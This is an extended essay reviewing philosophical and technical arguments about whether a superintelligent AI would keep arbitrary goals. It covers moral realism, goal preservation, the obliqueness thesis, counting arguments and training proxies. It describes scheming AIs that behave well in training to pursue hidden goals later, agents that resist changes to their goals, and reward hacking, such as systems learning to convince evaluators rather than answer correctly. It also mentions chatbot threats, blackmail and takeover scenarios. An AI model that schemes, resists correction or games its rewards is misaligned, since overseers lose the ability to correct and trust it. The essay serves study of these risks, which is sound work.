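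Not everyone accepts that education makes people more ethical. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* had never realised that academics believed this about college. But even if education does improve people, the effect may depend on values they already have. Someone who reads a former slave's memoir learns what slavery was like, and is horrified because they already hate suffering. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent could read the same memoir, predict every reader's horror and write an even more moving memoir, but it wouldn't be horrified, because it doesn't hate suffering. So education could make people more ethical without doing the same for this agent.

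Aaronson's argument is more persuasive for an AI that starts with some human concerns, since learning could extend them. He points out that ChatGPT doesn't obviously have a single goal, and that future systems may have partial or changeable goals.

Aaronson also describes the Second World War as a civilisation-scale test of orthogonality. He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people, while the academics who supported the Nazis were mostly second-rate. However, Armstrong lists some very able scientists who behaved appallingly, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics who became an ardent Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, the microbiologist who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. Neither a few counterexamples nor a single war can settle whether intelligence and morality tend to go together. Many of the scientists who helped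 the Allies had fled from a regime that wanted to kill them. Persecuting talented people makes a country more likely to lose a war, but it wouldn't weaken a superintelligence that needed no human staff.

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation, such as someone's pain, may depend on the same abilities as learning about the world in general, so that you couldn't remove one without damaging the other. Part of the evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, only that morality might be hard to remove. Dung replies that this confuses moral ability with moral motivation, since a torturer also has to be good at noticing pain.

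### Whether acting commits an agent to morality

Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant have tried to derive morality from what it takes to be an agent, which would avoid having to find moral facts in the world. Alan Gewirth argued, roughly, that agents can't achieve anything without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so each agent must claim a right to them. Since other agents need them for the same reason, he argued, consistency requires each agent to grant others the same right. A. Kornai, whom Armstrong cites, considered this argument a good starting point for thinking about the morality of AI.

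The usual objection is that consistency requires less than this. The pi agent can agree that you have as much reason to want freedom as it has to want computers, and still have no reason of its own to protect your freedom. In the same way, a football team can understand why its opponent wants to win without having to help.

Christine Korsgaard accepts this objection and tries to get around it. In her 1992 Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, she begins with the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they need to see themselves as someone in particular, such as a parent, a citizen or a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because that is part of what being a psychiatrist means to her.

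People can also step back from these roles and ask why any of them matter. Korsgaard answers that human beings need some such identity to have reasons for doing anything. She concludes that anyone who acts for reasons must value being the kind of creature that needs such an identity, which means valuing their own humanity. In a later essay, *Valuing Our Humanity*, she writes that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we express a value we necessarily place on ourselves.

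The argument so far only requires me to value my own humanity. To extend it to yours, Korsgaard argues that reasons cannot be essentially private, just as the meanings of words cannot be. If I call your name in the street, you will probably either stop or feel that you owe me an excuse for not stopping. If a stranger is tormenting you, you can ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The stranger realises that they would resent it and would think their tormentor had an obligation to stop. They would think so simply because they are a person. You are a person too, so they have to accept the same obligation towards you.

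This argument could fail for the pi agent at several points. The agent may not step back from its impulses at all, just as the workshop planner never questioned its score. A more reflective agent might value digits of pi without thinking that they matter because it values them, so it would not need to value itself as the source of their importance. It could also dislike being unplugged without resenting it, just as you can wish your chess opponent hadn't taken your queen without thinking they had a duty to leave it alone. If asked how it would like to be treated the way it treats humans, it could truthfully reply that it would compute fewer digits, without seeing that as a reason to stop dismantling the power station.

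Korsgaard thinks nobody who understands a tormented person's words can dismiss them as noise. That may be true of people, who are social animals. She also expects alien scientists to share our general ideas of right and good, though perhaps not our views about what is right. But she assumes these aliens are social too, and a machine that understands language perfectly might not be.

An agent may also fail to do what it ought to do. Korsgaard herself says that reflection has authority over us but not irresistible power, since we often fail to do what we have decided is right. If her argument is sound, an AI that takes everything people need is making a mistake about its reasons, but that would not stop it from taking everything.

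### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the case for danger to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

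They argue that a machine could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, which means the abilities people have, only greater. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so such a machine could too. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They conclude that an argument combining the thesis with the claim about escaping control is invalid, because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

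Müller and Cannon question whether instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. They point out that programs already play the board game Go far better than people but threaten nobody, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. A dangerous successor, which they call AlphaGo+++, would have to think more widely. It might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But if it can think of that, it seems arbitrary to assume that it couldn't also think that promises are worth keeping, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

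Häggström and Dung both reply that the AI can think about promises, but their effect on its choices is what matters. The thought that it can't win while turned off affects what the AI does, because it changes which plan the AI expects to win the most games. The thought that breaking a promise is wrong doesn't change how the AI ranks its plans, unless a broken promise would make people refuse to play.

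Müller and Cannon's own illustration fits this reply. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who surveys the whole battlefield and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general thinks more broadly than the soldier, but she gives up one instrumental goal for a larger one. She is still trying to win the war for her own side, and she can be brilliant at this without ever asking which side deserves to win.

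Häggström examines four explanations that Müller and Cannon consider for why a superintelligence might keep a terrible goal. The first is that it can't reflect on its goals, which he rules out because a superintelligence can do whatever people can. The second is that it revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. He rules this out too, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. The third, which he leaves open, is that it can reflect but rarely does. The fourth is that it reflects and decides to keep the goal.

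Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, because it has no other standard. If keeping its goal would lead to a trillion paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, it keeps its goal. Dung gives the more familiar example of supporting a football team. If you want your team to win, you have a reason not to become a supporter of the other side, because you might then go and play for them.

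Very occasionally, a change of goal meets the same standard. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. If the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, its captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. After careful reflection, the maximiser revises its final goal, as Müller and Cannon said it could, but it does so because there will then be more paperclips, not for moral reasons.

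The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't judge its goal by some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that an agent that did this had never been a pure paperclip maximiser, and that its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what his opponents dispute.

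The circularity weakens Bostrom's thesis only slightly. The workshop planner has a fixed goal, so the realist has to explain why a cleverer planner couldn't have one. The circularity matters more for predictions about real systems. People often seem to have many goals and no clear idea which are final, so they can use some of their goals to criticise others. If an AI's goals were equally mixed, it could judge them by more than one standard, and Müller and Cannon would have more reason to expect it to reconsider them.

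Müller and Cannon also consider an AI that knows what is right but has no motivation to do it. They treat this as an extra assumption, which would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. On Dung's reading, the thesis says that exactly this kind of agent is possible. Müller and Cannon wouldn't call a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence a superintelligence, but they accept that it could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe.

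### If the realists are right

Häggström accepts that if the Tall Order holds, most of his reply fails and the paperclip maximiser would probably abandon paperclips. But an AI could still compete with people for resources because it was moral. According to hedonistic utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure after subtracting suffering. As Häggström notes, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers what would happen if this theory were true and a superintelligence acted on it. Human brains turn matter into pleasure very inefficiently, so the AI would convert as much matter as it could, including our atoms, into "hedonium", whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second.

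If people can still choose the AI's values, Bostrom suggests they compromise by turning almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but keeping the Milky Way for humans. An AI bound to follow the utilitarian truth would have no reason to agree. *Against Coercion* similarly observes that an AI that discovered objective values would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to. Müller and Cannon even think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't endorse it.

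The realist argument is therefore reassuring only if the moral facts also favour leaving people what they need. Suppose someone thinks there is a 65% chance that moral realism is true, an 80% chance that a superintelligence would learn the moral facts, a 30% chance that those facts would motivate it strongly enough to override its other goals, and an 80% chance that they favour leaving people what they need, with each figure assuming the earlier claims are true. Multiplying these invented figures gives the whole argument about a 12% chance of being right. If this person would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 40%, the argument lowers it to about 35%. Häggström doesn't give figures for each premise, but he also concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk without removing it. He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%.

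There are also possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an AI's final goal as a point that moves as the AI revises it. Under orthogonality, the point could come to rest almost anywhere, while under the Tall Order it always ends up in the same place. But there might be a moderate number of resting places, some much better for people than others. Developers would then need to start an AI with a goal that leads to one of the good resting places, but that goal wouldn't have to be exactly right.

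## Whether a learning, reflecting mind would keep an arbitrary goal

Even if there are no moral facts, an AI's final goal might change as it develops. A superintelligence would probably start out much less capable, then learn, revise itself and perhaps compete with rivals. Several writers accept that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but doubt that a mind with such a history would end up as one. They mostly don't expect it to become kind instead. Jessica Taylor and the April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* explicitly deny that kindness follows from their arguments. Francis Heylighen comes closer to predicting kindness, at least for language models, but he attributes it to the human writing they learn from, not to their intelligence.

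### Why an agent would protect its goal

An agent is usually expected to keep its goal because it judges any change by the goal it has now, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser did. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and argues that for software it is in a sense more fundamental than survival. The pi agent loses little if its owners delete it and start an identical copy on another computer. If they leave it running but change its goal to calculating the square root of two, it will produce no more digits of pi, so it has a much stronger reason to stop them.

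*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a 2020 reply to the philosopher Totschnig, gives two conditions under which an agent never takes an action that would alter its utility function. The agent must care only about maximising that function, and it must be able to predict that the action would alter it. An agent with poor foresight might still lose its goal by accident.

Bostrom gives four reasons why a far-sighted agent might change a final goal on purpose. First, if potential partners expect the pi agent to break its promises, it may make keeping promises a final goal and let them inspect its code. Second, others may want it to have a different goal and reward it for complying, as the maximiser's captor did by offering to maintain a heap of paperclips. Third, an agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Fourth, part of a goal may take up memory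 that would be more valuable for something else. Suppose a rule about making paperclips on planets with two suns takes up memory worth five paperclips. The rule has a one-in-a-million chance of ever applying, and would then gain the agent a million paperclips. Its expected value is one paperclip, which is less than five, so the agent deletes it.

In all these cases except the goal about goals, changing the goal serves the old one. People are more relaxed about their goals changing. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. Bostrom suggests that we often let our goals drift because we don't know precisely what they are.

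### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be means-rational without protecting its goals. Means-rationality is taking suitable means to whatever ends you have. They distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold even for agents with ends as pointless as making paperclips.

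In one of Southan and colleagues' examples, as simplified by a critic, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal before the second. She paints all day without pressing it, and the next day she does no painting because she no longer wants the wall blue. Southan and colleagues conclude that she was never means-irrational, because she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time.

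The critic, in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, answers that Marian went wrong when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to throw away something you will need, but they make an exception for the goal itself, because by the time Marian fails to paint the wall, painting it is no longer her goal. The critic replies that people are means-irrational if they neglect a necessary means, whether or not they later count as having failed.

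The critic seems right about goals that concern the outside world. Suppose Marian had to choose between a pill that would paralyse her overnight and a pill that would make her forget about the wall. On the first day, she can see that the wall will stay half painted either way. If she wants a blue wall, the pills are equally bad. The forgetting pill is better only if she wants never to fail at a goal she still has.

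Another commenter expresses the difference in two formulas. An agent could maximise E[Σ V₀(sₜ)], which scores the whole future by the agent's present values, V₀. Or it could maximise E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)], which scores each moment by the values the agent will have at that moment. In both formulas, sₜ is the state of the world at time t and E is the average over possible outcomes.

Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips a day for ten days, or switch to wanting cakes after the first day and make ten cakes a day from then on. The first formula gives keeping the goal a score of 100 and switching a score of 10. The second gives both a score of 100, so the agent is indifferent between them. But if the agent could come to value grains of sand, the nearest beach would give it an enormous score for no work, so the second formula would make it switch immediately. The commenter finds such an agent strange,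 and adds that nobody seems to have found a satisfactory formula for an agent that is simply indifferent to changes in its goals.

Southan replied that the argument doesn't concern any particular utility function or predict what an agent will do. Keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and an AI might protect its goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence. The paper argues only that dropping a goal wouldn't be irrational.

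This makes the paper less reassuring than its abstract suggests. Developers who want agents that can finish long projects have a commercial reason to build ones that plan by their present goals, because an agent that leaves a wall half-painted isn't much use. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, even among agents whose desires are picked at random. The evidence from real systems is mixed. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* grants that early tests found something like goal preservation in several language models, but argues that later work did not support the prediction.

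### Goals about things that do not exist

An agent that tries to protect its goal may still find that it no longer knows what the goal requires. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. Imagine they had built a machine whose final goal was for as much phlogiston as possible to exist. The machine studies chemistry to find better ways of producing phlogiston and discovers that it doesn't exist.

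An agent that was built to maximize phlogiston and then learned that phlogiston doesn't exist could conclude that no possible future contains any, and so have no reason to do anything. It could instead produce charcoal, which chemists had thought was rich in phlogiston, or hydrogen, which some of them took to be phlogiston itself. Chemists had also described air in which nothing would burn as full of phlogiston, so the agent could strip the oxygen from the atmosphere, which would kill everyone. Each of these responses is fairly reasonable, but they lead to very different worlds, and the original goal doesn't determine which is right.

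Taylor's essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* bases one of its main arguments on this problem. The natural way to specify a goal is in terms of an ontology, a theory of what exists. As agents become more intelligent, they adopt more accurate ontologies, and their goals have to change to fit. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might translate its old goal into its new concepts, but Taylor finds the proposals she has looked at for doing this unsatisfying. She suggests that even paperclips are a natural thing to care about only at around human intelligence, and become a more awkward category as a mind's understanding of physics improves.

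Taylor thinks goals are oblique to intelligence, meaning that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing every agent to the same ones. She contrasts this with orthogonality, under which an agent's goals would stay the same as it became more intelligent, and with a "diagonal" view, under which all agents' goals would converge.

The preferences of Omohundro's traveller lead in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Taylor argues that unintelligent agents tend to have muddled preferences like these, and that intelligence puts pressure on them to become consistent. The traveller can stop going in circles by reversing any one of the three preferences, and which one is reversed determines whether the traveller's favourite city is Memphis, New York or Chicago. So intelligence rules out circular preferences without determining which city the traveller will like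 best.

Taylor finds the same pattern in logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A growing number of computer programs bet against each other on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets as it finds proofs. The market price of a bet serves as the probability. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so their prices never have to settle at 0 or 1 and can end up different in different markets. But the prices still move as the programs find connections with other statements. Taylor imagines adding statements about how good various outcomes are. The machine's estimates of value would then change as it reasoned further, and two such machines might end up with different estimates.

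A designer could avoid this by keeping the goal in a separate part of the program, as in the workshop planner. Taylor doubts that the separation would survive in a powerful system. Theorists imagining machines that search through vast numbers of programs have repeatedly found that one of those programs might take over the machine and pursue its own goal. These are mostly thought experiments, so they show only that a simple design could go wrong.

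She also argues that beliefs and values are hard to tell apart. Suppose a farming robot thinks wet and dry years are equally likely. Rice would yield 12 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, while millet would yield 6 in either. The robot expects 7 tonnes from rice and 6 from millet, so it plants rice. A second robot thinks a wet year is twice as likely as a dry one but cares only half as much about food grown in wet years. It gives rice a score of ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 4⅔ and millet ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 6 = 4. Its score for any crop is two-thirds of the first robot's, so the two robots will always make the same choice, and an observer can't tell from their choices which robot has which beliefs and values. Since learning changes beliefs, Taylor thinks it would be surprising if it left values unchanged. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. It shows that we can't always infer an agent's goal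 from its behaviour, but an agent can still have a fixed goal in its code.

Yudkowsky could accept most of this and still hold that a paperclip maximiser is possible. Taylor's argument mainly counts against strong orthogonality, since a goal that keeps needing translation adds a difficulty that other goals might not. She guesses that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off" from diagonal, though she admits she doesn't know exactly what question she is answering. Even so, she says obliqueness doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be morally good. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, adds that aligning superintelligences matters as much as ever as long as they could end up with different values, only some of which we could accept as our own.

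### Whether competition would remove pointless goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts Taylor's argument and also follows the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks the changes have a direction. On this view, minds that compete and improve themselves will tend towards wanting more intelligence for its own sake.

Part of the argument is that keeping an arbitrary goal burdens an agent. A paperclip maximiser has to keep translating between its best physics and the everyday concept of a paperclip. It has to go on treating paperclips as all that matters, even after learning that the goal was an accident of its training. It must also reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals without these burdens. The essay accepts the usual reply that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather computers for as long as these are useful,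 but argues that a rival that wants intelligence for its own sake would have an advantage when the world changes in ways neither of them foresaw.

The essay doesn't estimate the size of the disadvantage, which could be tiny. Suppose the rival grows by 10% a year and the paperclip maximiser by 9.99%. After a century, the rival is less than 1% larger. If both started with a single atom and somehow kept up this pace, they would run out of atoms in the observable universe in under 2,000 years, with the rival only about 19% ahead. That lead could decide a close fight, but it wouldn't reliably eliminate the loser. "More intelligence" may not be an easier goal to pursue either. There are many ways to be intelligent, and a mind that wanted more intelligence would also have to keep working out what counted as more.

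The rest of the argument is an analogy with evolution. Intelligence helps an animal in nearly every way of life, while a claw helps in only one. Evolution also tends to turn means into ends. People still enjoy sugar and sex, but the urge to explore the next valley has grown into an urge to map the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. The author takes this as a sign that goals broaden as intelligence grows. But human goals have broadened in many directions, and few people have made becoming cleverer their purpose in life. One commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the future.

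An agent with a silly goal might also gain control of everything before competition weeds it out, and then prevent any rival from arising. The author calls this the crux, and answers that permanent control would take a great deal of intelligence, because the agent would have to repair itself, watch for surprises and police its descendants. But a paperclip maximiser could do all that thinking for the sake of paperclips. The author accepts that the argument would be much less comforting if an agent could lock in such a goal early enough.

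Several commenters objected that hardly anyone holds the view under attack. One argued that strong orthogonality concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. It isn't a prediction of what will emerge when people train minds or let them compete, and this commenter thought it obvious that competition would favour some goals over others. People worried about AI have also discussed changing ontologies for years. These objections are a fair defence of Yudkowsky's claim. The essay works better as an argument about step 2, the goals that real agents are likely to have, and some popular accounts of the danger do make a literal paperclip maximiser sound like the expected result.

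For people, however, it might not matter much whether they faced the pi agent or one that wants ever more intelligence, since both need computers, metal and electricity. The author expects a real superintelligence to spend the stars on "higher capacity for spending stars", and says it might be utterly indifferent to whether we survive. The author also takes seriously the danger from a cruder system with access to laboratories, money and hacking tools, which could do enormous damage long before it reflected on anything.

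Which goals persist also depends on who selects the systems. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if AI improves slowly and people delete systems that misbehave, selection would favour friendly ones. The commenter adds that this works only if the systems aren't deceptive. Otherwise, people would also select for systems that hide their goals well.

### Whether intelligence needs values to work

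In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen argues that intelligence can't function without values. A living thing has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it dies, so natural selection favoured animals that could tell what was good for them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can harm it. The mechanisms that make these judgements also direct an animal's attention, so that it notices food and predators and ignores most of the background.

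Heylighen argues that without such a filter, a mind would have far too much to think about. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10^88 possible games. Outside chess, the possibilities are unlimited. An agent that first built a neutral picture of the world and then looked for the best way to serve an arbitrary goal would never finish. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and endless other possibilities.

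This shows that an intelligent agent needs a sense of what is relevant, but relevance depends on the agent's goal. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10^88 games, and the best of them learned which moves to focus on by training only to win. A paperclip maximiser could learn in the same way to track the price of steel and ignore the colour of the sunset. It also wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles. People build factories without one, and an agent in conflict with people would only have to plan better than they do.

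It is also doubtful whether a lesson from evolution carries over to systems that people build. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) points out that when an animal dies, everything it learned during its life is lost, and only a slight change in the mix of inherited traits reaches the next generation. AI training directly adjusts the network that will later do the work. The paper argues against expecting AI abilities to leap ahead as human ones did, but the difference should also make us cautious about assuming that built minds need the values that evolved ones have.

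Heylighen agrees that AI systems lack the drives of living things. They don't maintain themselves, natural selection hasn't made them fear death or seek dominance, and they get their goals from their users. A highly capable system that works towards whatever goal a user types in seems to support the orthogonality thesis, but Heylighen answers that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because the same texts contain both. A model will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation, since that is what people write. For the same reason, he says there is zero chance that a model designing a paperclip factory would suggest using human flesh as raw material.

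Heylighen concludes that language models give ethical answers by default and that we can dismiss fears of AI wanting to wipe us out. This is the most optimistic of these arguments, but it depends on the text the models are trained on, so it would not apply to a superintelligence that learned mainly by trial and error. Even for language models, putting the risk at zero is too confident, because people also write about fraud, war and murder, and developers train the models further in ways that don't just imitate human text. Heylighen describes an AI that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects further training to prevent obvious wrongs like this one, though he accepts that users can sometimes get around such safeguards.

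## What goals training gives to language models

Heylighen expects language models to have decent values because of how developers train them, while other writers expect the opposite from the same training. So Step 2, the claim that the agents people build may well have goals that leave humans out, depends largely on what training does.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it further by giving it examples of good answers, or by rewarding answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. In both stages, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent makes many small adjustments to the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, to improve its score on the training task. Unlike the programmer of the workshop planner, developers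 don't write a goal into the network. If the finished model has goals, they are a by-product of these adjustments.

### The counting argument

An AI could do well in training with many different goals, only a few of which its developers intended. According to the counting argument, it will probably end up with one of the others. Joe Carlsmith gave a version of this argument in a report on scheming, which is when an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. He argued that there are more possible schemers than honest AIs, because an AI that does well honestly needs a fairly specific goal, such as being helpful, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. For example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and one that wants to make paperclips both have a reason to behave well until they are free to pursue those goals.

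Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer that the same reasoning implies that training should almost always produce networks that are useless on new problems, which we know is false. There are far more ways to memorise sums than to learn addition, because a network that has only memorised its training examples could give any answer to a new sum, while one that has learned to add must give the correct answer.

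In one experiment, networks learned to add after researchers trained them on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two numbers below 10,000. Each of the other sums could get any of 19,999 answers, so the number of ways to get the training sums right and answer the rest arbitrarily has more than 430 million digits. Practically none of these ways gets even half of the new sums right.

In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers rewarded networks for failing on new examples. The resulting networks had nearly perfect scores on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that scored 98.5% on the test.

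The usual reply is that the addition example should count programs instead of behaviours. Suppose we pick a 20-bit program at random. A program that adds takes 10 bits and the computer ignores the rest, so 2^10 = 1,024 of the possible programs add. A program that memorises needs 14 bits to store the training answers and 4 more to set its answers to new sums. Those 4 bits allow 16 different memorisers, and the 2 ignored bits give 4 copies of each, so 64 programs memorise. Although there are 16 ways to memorise and only one way to add, a random program is 16 times as likely to add as to memorise. Counted this way, simple rules have an advantage, so we should expect networks to generalise.

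A commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope argues that the worry about goals still holds after this correction. A very capable AI that understood its training could do well in it with any goal, because it would behave well in order to get what it wanted later. The commenter argues that "pursue whatever happens to be stored here" is then a simpler design than "be helpful", and that the stored goal could easily be random. The commenter accepts that this applies only to an AI already able to scheme, and that scheming takes extra work because a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the cover story.

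Simply counting the rules that fit the training data is a poor way to predict what simpler systems learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to fix the problem, as another of Belrose and Pope's commenters notes, although someone relying on counting might have expected it to be hopeless because astronomically many rules would fit the training levels.

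However, a preference for simple rules can also lead to the wrong goals. Going to the end of the level is simpler than finding a coin, and human values are full of exceptions and fine distinctions. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training might settle on a simpler approximation to our values even if only the right values fitted the data perfectly.

Any count also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random straight line between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random, and 1/2 if we choose a random distance from the centre along a radius. A "random" line has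 no definite meaning until we specify how to draw it, and the post argues that the same is true of a "random" goal.

One commenter objected that friendly goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals on almost any reasonable way of counting. The post's author replied that very few of the possible strings of DNA that would produce something as clever as a mouse would produce an animal with legs, but evolution produces legs all the time. The commenter's own estimates also depended almost entirely on the details of training. The commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at practically nil, then raised it to about 20% for one that starts from pre-training on human text and about 50% after further training, but called these the first numbers that came to mind.

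Belrose and Pope go too far when they put the chance of AI systems spontaneously becoming schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. They refute the inference that a type of goal is more likely because there are more goals of that type, and they mention some reasons to think that networks are biased against scheming. But refuting an argument for scheming is not strong evidence against it. The counting argument is still a reason not to assume that a system has the intended goal, though how likely it is to have a bad one depends on training.

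Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a definite goal that training could get wrong. Their example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that evolution could not have distinguished frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at small black dots, because nearly every black dot in a pond is a fly. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in situations they are likely to meet. This is a good answer for a frog that stays in its pond, but it is less convincing for an AI that becomes able to seize a data centre, because its training may never have included a real opportunity to do so.

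### Human concepts or unpredictable proxies

Thorstad examines what he calls the argument from misalignment, which holds that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that these agents would pursue things such as power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument works only if the agents are very badly misaligned. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect misalignment that severe and finds none sufficient.

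Developers may reward the wrong thing. An agent meant to keep tomatoes watered was rewarded for seeing few dry ones, so it put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. One agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Finally, developers may fail to notice a bad goal, because networks are hard to interpret and an agent with such a goal may hide it.

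Thorstad replies that these examples involve very simple systems, and that a superintelligence would not need its instructions spelled out like a legal contract. He follows the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well enough that they are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that a model trained on text about nearly everything is unlikely to start hoarding keys.

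This shows that language models can interpret instructions sensibly, which earlier writers often assumed would be hard. But GPT-4o had no opportunity to act, and, as MIRI points out, an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. Flawed rewards also occur outside simple games. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one experiment rewarded AI systems for answers that human evaluators judged correct. The systems got better at convincing the evaluators but no better at giving correct answers.

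Language models can pursue keys they don't need. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate simple mazes. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in identical mazes without a key.

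So Thorstad was too confident that broad training prevents this kind of mistake. Still, the model reached the goal in 99% of the runs with the door removed, and did not abandon it to hoard keys. The researchers call the key a distractor, and an agent that gets distracted by keys is a much smaller problem than one that wants keys above all else.

MIRI, which is more pessimistic about training, separates two problems. Outer alignment is choosing the right goal for an AI, and inner alignment is getting the AI to adopt any chosen goal. A genie that grants exactly what you wished for poses only the first problem. MIRI thinks we are far from solving the second. Training rewards behaviour, and an AI can learn the behaviour for reasons that have little to do with why developers rewarded it. MIRI compares this with training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns to connect certain acts with the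 whip, but doesn't come to share your wish to stay alive.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to want unpredictable proxies for what its developers rewarded, and expects these proxies to diverge from the real target as the AI becomes more capable. Its main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but people came to want many other things, including sweet and fatty food. Wanting these foods led people to eat well until they invented junk food.

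Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, identifies an important weakness in the analogy between evolution and training. Evolution could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because nobody had the concept of a gene. A language model has to understand helpfulness and honesty early in pre-training, just to predict what people will write. When developers later reward honest answers, training can build on a concept the model already has. This doesn't guarantee that the model will care about honesty, but it makes that more likely than it was for our ancestors to care about spreading their genes.

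Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about AI often treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat its absence as evidence that alignment is easy. If the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users in 2023 count as evidence, so should the many conversations in which chatbots behave well, including on topics their developers never trained them for. MIRI could answer that good behaviour isn't informative while an AI has no real chance of taking over, since even a moderately clever schemer would behave well until it had one.

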